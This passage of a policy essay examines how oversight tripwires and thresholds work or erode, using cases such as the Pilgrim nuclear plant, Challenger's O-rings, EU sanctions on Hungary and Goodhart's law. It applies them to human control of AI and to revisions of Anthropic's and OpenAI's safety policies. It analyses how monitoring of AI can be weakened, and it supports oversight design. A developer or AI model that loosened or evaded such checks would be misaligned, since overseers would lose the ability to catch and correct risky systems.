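The NRC's regional office handles the milder cases, and senior managers take over for the last two columns. The NRC publishes the readings and its letters to operators, and discusses each plant's results at an annual public meeting.

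### One plant's four years in Column 4

The Pilgrim plant in Plymouth, Massachusetts, had so many unplanned shutdowns in 2013 that two indicators turned white, which put it in Column 3. The indicators later returned to green. But inspectors found that Entergy, the plant's operator, had not adequately worked out why the shutdowns happened, so they opened two white findings that kept the plant under extra scrutiny. The NRC's review of its own conduct, *Inspection Procedure 95003* (Bickett 2018), singles out this rare decision for praise. If the response had depended on the indicators alone, the scrutiny would have ended with the causes unresolved.

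In January 2015 a safety relief valve failed, much as another had in 2013, and the NRC added a third white finding. None of the three was above low to moderate significance. But the first two had been open for more than five quarters, so the plant belonged in Column 4 of the matrix. Regional managers considered making an exception because the NRC was about to change the rules for counting white results, but they decided against it.

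According to the NRC, inspectors then examined the plant in three phases between January 2016 and January 2017. In August 2017 the agency sent Entergy a letter listing what it had to do before Pilgrim could leave Column 4. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Increased Oversight at Pilgrim Nuclear Power Plant* gives the number of required items as 156. In 2018 the NRC spent about 11,300 hours on Pilgrim, twice as many as on a comparable plant in Column 1. Pilgrim returned to Column 1 in March 2019. Entergy shut it permanently less than three months later, as it had planned since 2015.

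The matrix forced a response to problems that a busy regulator could easily have let pass, and Entergy could not end the scrutiny with a few good quarters. But after the plant entered Column 4, it took almost two years to agree on a list of repairs, and the plant kept running throughout. Of the nine other plants that had been in Column 4 at some point since 2000, seven stayed there for two to four years. An office losing its experienced staff might not have that long to respond.

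The matrix also depends on what inspectors write down. Bickett found that in 2013 they closed ten of Pilgrim's event reports without recording any failing by the operator, although a limited check suggested that six findings could have been justified. Had inspectors recorded those findings, the NRC might have responded differently at the time.

### When nearly everything is green

Critics have long complained that almost all the indicators stay green. The American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of 95 reactors were in Column 1 for 2025. The other five were in Column 2, according to the NRC. Either the plants are performing well or the thresholds are too loose, and we can't tell which from the colours.

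The long-term record makes the complaint less convincing. In *Nuclear Safety Imperfection* (2015), Lochbaum counted only three reactors that stayed in Column 1 for all of the first 56 quarters. Nearly every reactor therefore set off at least one stronger response in those 14 years, although few did at any one time. Outsiders can check this because the NRC publishes the results. *Reactor Performance* (2024), by the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear, lists every reactor's column for each quarter from 2000 to 2023.

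The NRC has now reduced the inspections used to assign the colours. A vote in March 2026, together with other recent and proposed changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's fact sheet *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The law firm Morgan Lewis puts the cut in security inspections at about 50% (*Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). The commissioners also changed the test for whether a problem is more than minor (Herrera, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). Two inspectors instead of four will check how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems, which was the weakness at Pilgrim. They will visit every three years (Obadina and Siwy, *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*), whereas the NRC made these checks at Pilgrim every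 two years.

The NRC's reason is that plants have performed better since 2000, and it makes sense to spend less time on plants that rarely have problems. But less inspection time produces fewer findings. If inspectors find problems at the same rate per hour, a 38% cut in hours turns 100 findings into 62 without any change at the plants. Anyone comparing the 2030 colours with the 2025 colours will have to allow for this.

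### Thresholds that managers may revise

Kruger National Park in South Africa uses a looser arrangement, which grew out of research on its rivers in the 1990s. Managers set "thresholds of potential concern", the upper and lower limits of acceptable change in things like rivers and vegetation. Foxcroft's *Developing thresholds of potential concern for invasive alien species* extended them to non-native plants and animals.

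When a river reading reaches its threshold, staff send a management committee a notice with the data, the likely consequences and a proposed action. An investigation into the cause follows. Managers may then act, or decide the threshold was wrong and revise it.

This approach suits a savanna, where rainfall and fire cause large natural swings and ecologists are often unsure where harm begins. It would suit early measurements of human control for the same reason. If the council's reading drops below 60% because officers now skip garden sheds, it may be sensible to improve the indicator.

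The risk is that revising the threshold becomes the usual response to a crossing. Managers at Kruger National Park set a yearly target for the area to burn, and between 2002 and 2006 fires generally exceeded it. Very large fires accounted for 77% of the burnt area. Managers developed new thresholds for how varied the fires were, and after some adjustment no reading had crossed them. The new thresholds may well have been better, but the absence of crossings is weak evidence when managers have just adjusted the thresholds.

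Biggs, Ferreira and colleagues (2011), in *Taking stock after a decade*, judged that the thresholds had worked in a number of cases in South Africa's national parks and had run into conceptual and practical limits in others. This record is much vaguer than the NRC's, where any white result leads to an extra inspection. An institution that copies Kruger should log every crossing and its outcome. If eight of the first ten crossings ended in a looser threshold and none in action, that would be a good reason to bring in someone from outside.

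### A bat monitored to extinction

The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a 3.5-gram bat that lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) describes how the government failed to save it. The bat was common until the 1980s. Surveys in 1994 and 1998 showed a marked decline, and from 2004 scientists monitored it intensively under a national recovery plan.

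Between 1994 and 2006 the bat population fell by more than 80%. Scientists urged the environment minister to catch some of the remaining bats and breed them in captivity. But nobody had agreed in advance how low the population could fall before the government had to start captive breeding, and the scientists had no authority to start it themselves.

In January 2009, the biologist Lindy Lumsden warned that perhaps 20 Christmas Island pipistrelle bats were left and could be gone within six months. One roost had shrunk from 54 bats to four in three years, according to Mongabay's *Extinction of Christmas Island pipistrelle bat predicted in less than six months* (2009). At that rate, more than half of the remaining bats would disappear with each year of delay. The minister asked for advice, recommended a trial with a similar species, and set up a working group. On 1 July, the government decided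 to catch the bats. Its team found only one, failed to catch it, and last heard its call on 26 August.

Martin and colleagues contrast this with the orange-bellied parrot, which had its own recovery team from the 1980s. In March 2010 the team concluded that the parrot would be extinct in the wild within three to five years. Work on catching young birds for a captive population began within a day, and the team had an action plan within three weeks. The specialists made the decision, and ministers then supported it.

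The comparison isn't quite fair to the officials responsible for the bat, because about 170 parrots were already in captivity and the parrot team was expanding an existing programme. Nobody knew for certain what was killing the bats, and Martin and colleagues accept that captive breeding might have failed. But the delay helped neither the bat nor other species, while an explicit decision to give up on the bat would at least have freed money for the others.

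### Hungary and the missing votes

Under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, a member state can lose some of its rights, including its vote, for a serious and persistent breach of the union's values. The European Parliament opened the procedure against Hungary in September 2018 over concerns about corruption, the courts and press freedom under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán.

The next step needed the support of four-fifths of member states, and all the others would have had to agree to take away Hungary's vote. Népszava's *Magyar Péter az Európai Parlament elnökével tárgyalt* explains that governments held regular hearings but never voted, because too few of them supported going further. Meanwhile, Hungary kept its vote. For several years Poland was under the same procedure, so each country could protect the other from sanctions.

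The EU had more effect when it withheld money. At the end of 2022, member states suspended €6.3 billion of funding (Law Society of Ireland, *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters*, 2026), which required a qualified majority instead of unanimity. The money stayed frozen until Hungary fixed specified problems and the other governments agreed to release it, so indecision now hurt Orbán. Separate conditions held up over €10 billion of pandemic recovery money. The EU approved Hungary's plan for spending it in December 2022, but regular payments had still not begun in July 2026 (Bonini, 2026).

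The freeze was incomplete. In December 2023 the European Commission unblocked €10.2 billion of other funds after Hungary changed its court system (Portfolio, *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary*, 2023). The decision came the day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block Ukraine's membership talks, and many members of the European Parliament suspected a deal.

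Orbán lost Hungary's April 2026 election after 16 years in power. Péter Magyar's new government strengthened the anti-corruption authority, tightened the rules on declaring assets and gave courts more control over prosecutors' decisions (Calea Europeană, *Comisia Europeană propune deblocarea a 4,2 miliarde de euro*, 2026). In October the EU lifted its 2022 suspension of funds to Hungary and freed €4.2 billion (Euronews, *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn*, 2026). In November the Commission cleared only part of a €10 billion recovery payment (Euronews, *Commission partially clears Hungary's €10bn cash on rule of law*, 2026).

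The Article 7 case against Hungary is still open after eight years. The European Parliament was expected to vote in December 2026 on closing it, which needs a two-thirds majority (tportal, *Mađarska mijenja zakone i vraća europski novac, no u Bruxellesu nema suglasnosti*). In a debate on 24 November, the centre-right wanted to reward the reforms, while social democrats, greens and the left were more cautious (ABC Color, *La Eurocámara tantea el cierre del expediente a Hungría*, 2026). Article 7 sets no concrete requirements like those for the frozen funds, but Tineke Strik, the Dutch member in charge of the case, said in September that there was a list of criteria to assess (LB.ua, *ЗМІ*, 2026). One is repealing a law that restricts children's access to books and films about homosexuality or gender transition, which the new government had not done by then.

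The funding freeze may partly explain Orbán's defeat. Klára Dobrev, a Hungarian social democrat, said in the debate that his system collapsed because the money stopped, and Magyar campaigned on getting the funds back. But Orbán governed for more than three years after the freeze began, and voters had other reasons to remove him. The case is good evidence that a default can stay in place for years, but much weaker evidence that it can reverse a decline.

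### Authority and defaults

| Case | Who could act | If nobody decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim | The NRC, under a written rule | Extra inspection continued | Entergy completed 156 required items |
| Pipistrelle | A minister, with no duty to act | Monitoring continued | Extinction |
| Parrot | A standing team of specialists and officials | The team could start without waiting | Captures began within a day |
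| Article 7 | Member governments, by very large majorities | Hungary kept its vote | Hearings and no vote |
| Frozen EU funds | Member governments, by a qualified majority | The money stayed frozen | Reforms after a change of government |

In all five cases the decision-makers knew about the problem, so better data would probably not have changed much. Responses were stronger where a body had both the authority and the duty to act, or where inaction hurt whoever had caused the problem.

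The parrot case weakens the argument for numerical tripwires, because the team acted quickly without one. It could do so because its members agreed on what they wanted and nobody powerful lost anything as a result. Neither condition is likely to hold when a review could restrict a profitable AI system, so a written rule matters more there. The evidence also comes from only five cases with known outcomes, and a different selection might support a different conclusion.

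### Who could review a loss of human control

An AI company's board could already order a review of declining human involvement, but directors answer to investors who may lose money if work slows. Outside reviewers whom the board cannot dismiss would be more independent, though they would still need access to the evidence and the freedom to publish it, which METR did not fully have at Anthropic.

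The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can insist on answers because it can suspend a plant's operating licence. An AI regulator would need comparable leverage, such as the power to hold back a new model. The proposal for comprehension audits includes similar leverage, because work stops by default if an audit does not take place in time.

For a ministry, the natural candidates are a parliamentary committee and the national audit office. Auditors can usually publish criticism but not order changes. Parliament could make up for this by permitting the ministry to use AI only for a limited period. In the invented housing ministry, permission to draft laws with AI might lapse six months after a reading crosses the tripwire, unless parliament has received the review and voted to renew the permission. Ministers who wanted to keep the system would then have a reason to get the review finished.

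No existing international body could order such a review and enforce its findings. A treaty that required nearly all governments to agree before acting would repeat the weakness of Article 7, especially as several governments might be protecting their own AI companies. A secretariat could instead have a standing duty to open a review and publish the results without a vote. A smaller group of countries could go further and make access to something valuable, such as shared computing power, conditional on completing the review. Countries outside the group would be unaffected, and members might leave if they feared falling behind.

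### Whether reviewers could still reverse the decline

The Australian government had the skill to act when it hesitated over the pipistrelle, because people had known how to keep similar bats in captivity for 40 years. An institution that hesitates over AI could lose the skill to act while it waits.

Suppose the council's review requires people to check 200 planning files without AI, at three hours each, for a total of 600 hours. If eight officers can still do this work and each can spare ten hours a week, the review will take seven and a half weeks. With four officers it would take 15 weeks and miss the three-month deadline, and with two it would take 30. A deadline that was easy to meet in 2026 could be impossible by 2031 because fewer officers can check files without AI, which is also why the council needs the review.

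The council could prepare by keeping a list of retired officers willing to return, or by agreeing to share reviewers with neighbouring councils. It could also let a rival AI system check most of the files, while people check a random 50 unaided to find out how far to trust it. Fifty files take 150 hours, which even two officers could manage in under eight weeks. But if both systems tend to miss the same errors, the officers checking the 50 files would have to find them, so they need to be among the best.

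Reviewers also need a remedy that the institution can sustain. Suppose the council receives 1,000 applications a year and its remaining officers can decide 400 without the AI system. Suspending the system would leave 600 applicants without an answer after a year. Councillors would probably lift the suspension within weeks, and the supplier would know that from the start.

A freeze on new uses is easier to keep in place. But a late report could hold up a tool that would have helped people, and opponents of the system might drag out the review to prolong the freeze. The council could allow one short extension, with published reasons, and let an outside auditor finish a review that runs past it.

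A freeze doesn't restore any skill, so the council would also have to provide practice. It could set aside 100 of the 1,000 applications each year for trainees to decide without AI, supervised by officers who still know how. If each officer can supervise 25 of these cases a year on top of other work, the council needs four such officers, so it should open its review while it still has more than four.

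## How baselines and thresholds are weakened

The town council has to hold a review if officers read fewer than 60% of planning files, and it could have to give up a convenient AI system as a result. Councillors who want to avoid the review can hire more officers, but it is cheaper to count skimmed files as read, vote to lower the tripwire to 50%, or press officers to click through files faster. None of this requires dishonesty. Governments openly picked favourable base years for the Kyoto Protocol, and expert raters can relax their standards without noticing.

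### Burnt seals on the space shuttle

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings about 7 mm thick sealed the joints against hot gas. The design allowed for no erosion of the rings, because gas was never supposed to reach them. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 1.3 mm into one ring.

Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes what engineers did next at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters. At first they thought the damage was a local fault and tried to fix it. When erosion returned in 1984, they calculated that gas could remove at most 2.3 mm of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring with 2.4 mm missing still sealed, so they recommended that flights continue. In April 1985, gas burned 4.3 mm into a ring, almost twice the calculated maximum, and damaged the back-up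 ring behind it. NASA then imposed a formal restriction on launches, but waived it for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

Each decision to launch the space shuttle had supporting data and a signature. But the engineers had begun to compare the O-ring damage on each flight with the damage on earlier flights instead of with a standard of no damage. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, criticised the claim that, because erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed, the rings had a "safety factor of three". The rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant the engineers did not fully understand the joint.

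On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching Challenger the next morning because freezing weather was forecast. They wanted a minimum of 12°C, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. A NASA manager complained that the eve of a launch was a bad time to invent new launch criteria, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says that schedule pressure had reversed the burden of proof, so that people urging caution had to prove the launch unsafe. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

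NASA would have found it harder to dismiss a minimum temperature agreed years earlier. But even that might have failed, because managers had grown used to waiving the restriction they already had.

### Whether AI companies are drifting too

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies show four mechanisms that preceded earlier disasters. The Challenger disaster illustrates production pressure and false assurance from past success. Structural secrecy, in which an organisation's internal divisions stop warnings from reaching the people who could act on them, contributed to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The erosion of independent oversight contributed to two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees had done much of the aircraft's safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and the regulator's managers had overruled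 its engineers.

Commercial rivalry and competition between the United States and China put pressure on AI companies to weaken their baselines and thresholds. Each release that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next. Safety researchers' findings may not reach the people who decide on releases. The companies also write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. The evidence is strongest for self-enforcement, which anyone can confirm by reading the policies. The evidence for the other mechanisms is mostly public resignations and general arguments about incentives.

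Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has limits. They chose well-documented disasters, so their cases cannot show how often drift leads to disaster. Investigators can measure an eroded O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning at all. AI companies also discuss the dangers of their work much more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness helps while the incentives stay the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. They also accept that companies learning from experience, not just those that are drifting, would rewrite their safety policies.

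### Anthropic's revised commitments

Those policies set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They do not measure how much influence people keep, so a model could stay below every threshold while a ministry followed its advice on every law. Their revision history is still useful because it shows what happens to thresholds when the organisation that set them can also change them.

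Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, the company replaced this commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

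Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, in which case it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. If competitors are close behind and careless, Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider doing so.

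Anthropic's reason is that risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous. He added that people had relied on those commitments when making important decisions. However, Anthropic had already warned in a footnote to its 2024 policy that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the new reporting but worried that other companies would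 use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The other revisions went in both directions.

| Version | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; no fixed safety buffer | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
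| 2.2, May 2025 | Main security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Strictest safeguards depend on competitors | Regular risk reports and public safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | | A trust that oversees the company can request outside reviews |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer staff must receive unredacted risk reports | Public reports must disclose redactions |

Anthropic loosened some requirements after failing to meet them. In 2024 it reported finishing its latest tests three days late, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It also reported that its tests in one area had not been designed around the required buffer, a sixfold gap in computing power between the alarm level and the dangerous level. It then dropped the fixed figure. Anthropic said that the short interval had led to rushed tests, and that nobody could yet calculate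 the buffer precisely. Both reasons are plausible, but an organisation that was gradually weakening its safeguards could give the same ones.

### A threshold that depends on its baseline

The July 2026 revision also changed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities improve at twice the rate from before AI contributed much to the research and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In the policy's example, ninefold progress in a year would have to become 81-fold, because two years at the old rate give 9 × 9.

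Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to threefold a year, but AI kept it at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains. Anthropic decided that this would not count, because the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself, and a steady rate might stay steady. That makes sense for the threshold's purpose, but it would be a poor way to track human influence, since half the progress in this example already depends on AI.

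In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applied the new definition to the company's models as of 15 July, a week after the revision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated from the private version of the report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold of 2 had not been crossed, but a baseline rate 2% lower would have raised the factor to 2.01.

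On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day, it disclosed in a stock-market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Acting on a forecast is sensible here, because by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But the policy automatically requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold, and it is unclear whether an expected crossing counts. Otherwise, a review depends on the trust that oversees the company requesting one, or on Anthropic choosing to hold one.

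Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic that month also raised the safety standards it must meet before training its next models, and delayed that training by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers needed to slow down enough to proceed safely. The delay is evidence against the view that safety standards are steadily loosening, but it was voluntary, so outsiders cannot count on another.

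### OpenAI's revised framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework changed similarly in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of dangerous capability, including persuasion. The second version dropped persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its rules for users and for how its models behave. Of the four, persuasion was probably the most relevant to gradual disempowerment, since a persuasive system can change what people want without taking any decisions away from them.

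In the second version, OpenAI also said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Sam Coggins and colleagues argued later in 2025 that the framework did not guarantee any particular safety practice.

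When both companies have clauses like these, each can treat the other's looser safeguards as a reason to loosen its own. Each step might be defensible given what the competitor has done, even as both companies move further from their original safeguards.

### When a measure becomes a target

People can also weaken a threshold without changing its wording. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. The usual version of Goodhart's law today is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

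English ambulance services in the early 2000s had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that about a third of the services appeared to have "corrected" some response times to bring them under eight minutes. Services also disagreed about when to start the clock and what counted as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category, and others more than half. The target probably made some ambulances faster, but nobody could tell from the published figures how much faster.

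A quota for human involvement could fail in the same way. Suppose an agency's AI system makes 10,000 decisions a year, and its reviewers have 2,000 hours to check them. A proper review takes half an hour, so they can do 4,000. A new rule then requires people to approve at least 60% of decisions, and later the caseload doubles. For the table, suppose that reviewers catch 50% of errors when they have 30 minutes per case, 30% when they have 20 minutes, and 10% when they have ten.

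| Decisions a year | Rule | Cases reviewed | Time per case | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | No quota | 4,000 | 30 minutes | 20% |
| 10,000 | 60% quota | 6,000 | 20 minutes | 18% |
| 20,000 | No quota | 4,000 | 30 minutes | 10% |
| 20,000 | 60% quota | 12,000 | 10 minutes | 6% |

With the quota, the agency reports more human involvement but catches fewer errors. Reviewers could also meet the quota by choosing the simplest cases, where their catch rate would matter even less.

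Even a 100% quota may achieve little. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety said no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval is meaningless if the person doesn't understand the work. When Claude "leads" a research task at Anthropic, for example, a person still approves the output, but the definition of "leads" doesn't require that person to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

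The agency could pick a few approvals at random each month and ask the reviewers to explain them, instead of setting a quota. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. If the agency also sets a minimum review time, it should look for a cluster of reviews that end just after the minimum. With a 20-minute minimum, many reviews lasting 20 or 21 minutes and few lasting 25 would suggest that staff were waiting for the time to pass.

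### Making thresholds harder to move

The easiest safeguard is to archive every definition. Anthropic keeps all versions of its policy online, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of completed or changed safety goals. Anyone can compare a goal the company declared complete in October 2026 with what it promised in February. But the policy page links to marked-up comparisons for most of the small revisions and not for version 3.0, the largest. An archive also can only expose a change, not prevent it, and the change may already be in force by then.

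A public log should record when a company crosses a threshold, as well as changes to the policy's wording. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website that the company had met its threshold for automated research, although its policy page lists even minor edits. ETV Bharat quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish, a few days before the filing, promising a report on where the company stood against its policy. A rule could require a log entry within a week of any crossing, even if the full explanation takes longer.

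Ambulance services would have found it harder to alter their recorded response times if an independent body had held the original records. For the town council, an outside auditor could receive the software logs automatically each night. METR had a weaker arrangement at Anthropic, which could redact non-public information from the published review. But METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

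When a definition changes, the best protection is to run the old and new series in parallel. Suppose the council decides in 2030 that officers have read a file if they opened every document in it. The share is 62% under the old definition and 78% under the new one. Without the old series, the change in definition would look like a 16-point improvement. The council should publish both series for at least two years and keep the 60% tripwire on the old one for that period. This adds little work when software already records the data, but a lot when officers have to collect it by hand. Anthropic could similarly report whether its models would have crossed the threshold as worded before July 2026.

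Loosening a threshold should be harder than tightening it, but Anthropic uses the same process for both. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the oversight trust. The company says it will try not to make its safety goals less ambitious just because it cannot meet them. However, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* records that the company promised in its 2024 policy to publish changes before they took effect, whereas its current policy allows publication on the same day.

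The council could allow a simple majority to tighten the tripwire, but require two-thirds of councillors, an auditor's opinion and three months' notice to loosen it. It would also need a way to classify changes that tighten the tripwire in some cases and loosen it in others. One test is to apply the old and new rules to every past reading and a few invented ones. If any reading triggers an alarm under the old rule but not the new one, the change counts as a loosening. The council should also ban loosening while the reading is within five points of the tripwire, because the temptation to loosen it is strongest then.

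Expiry dates work better for exceptions than for thresholds. If a threshold expired, councillors could remove it by doing nothing. A temporary exception should end automatically, but NASA's experience shows that this isn't enough. Each waiver of its launch restriction covered a single flight, and managers kept issuing new ones. The council could require new evidence for every renewal and refuse a third exception for the same problem until an outside reviewer has examined it.

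### Telling learning from drift

All these safeguards also make mistakes harder to correct. Anthropic set its sixfold buffer before anyone knew how to measure it, and the council chose 60% by intuition. If an institution cannot change a bad threshold, its staff will probably start to ignore it, and may then ignore the good ones too. GovAI concluded that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow. Kruger National Park's managers revise their thresholds for similar reasons.

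Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial test for telling learning from drift. A company's revisions should follow new safety information if it is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's release, if it is drifting. Suppose a company loosens its policy six times, always in a month when a rival has released a major model. If such releases happen in a third of all months, the chance of this coincidence is (1/3)^6, or about one in 700. But if they happen in 11 months out of 12, the chance is (11/12)^6, or 59%, and the pattern is almost no evidence of drift. AI companies now release models so often that the timing of revisions may reveal little.

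Anthropic's 2026 rewrite exposes a deeper problem with the test. The company openly gave competition as its reason, which looks like drift, but it also argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If that is right, competitors' behaviour is relevant to safety. Judging the rewrite therefore requires assessing that argument, and knowing the date of the revision doesn't help with this.

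A better test is to write down in advance what evidence would justify a change. In 2026, the council could agree to lower its tripwire if officers catch as many planted errors in files they skim as in files they read in full, and to raise it if officers miss more errors than expected while the figure is above 60%. If councillors later propose 50% and produce that evidence, the proposal probably reflects something they have learned. If their main argument is that the next council has already moved to 50%, they should have to meet the higher bar for loosening, even if 50% is right.
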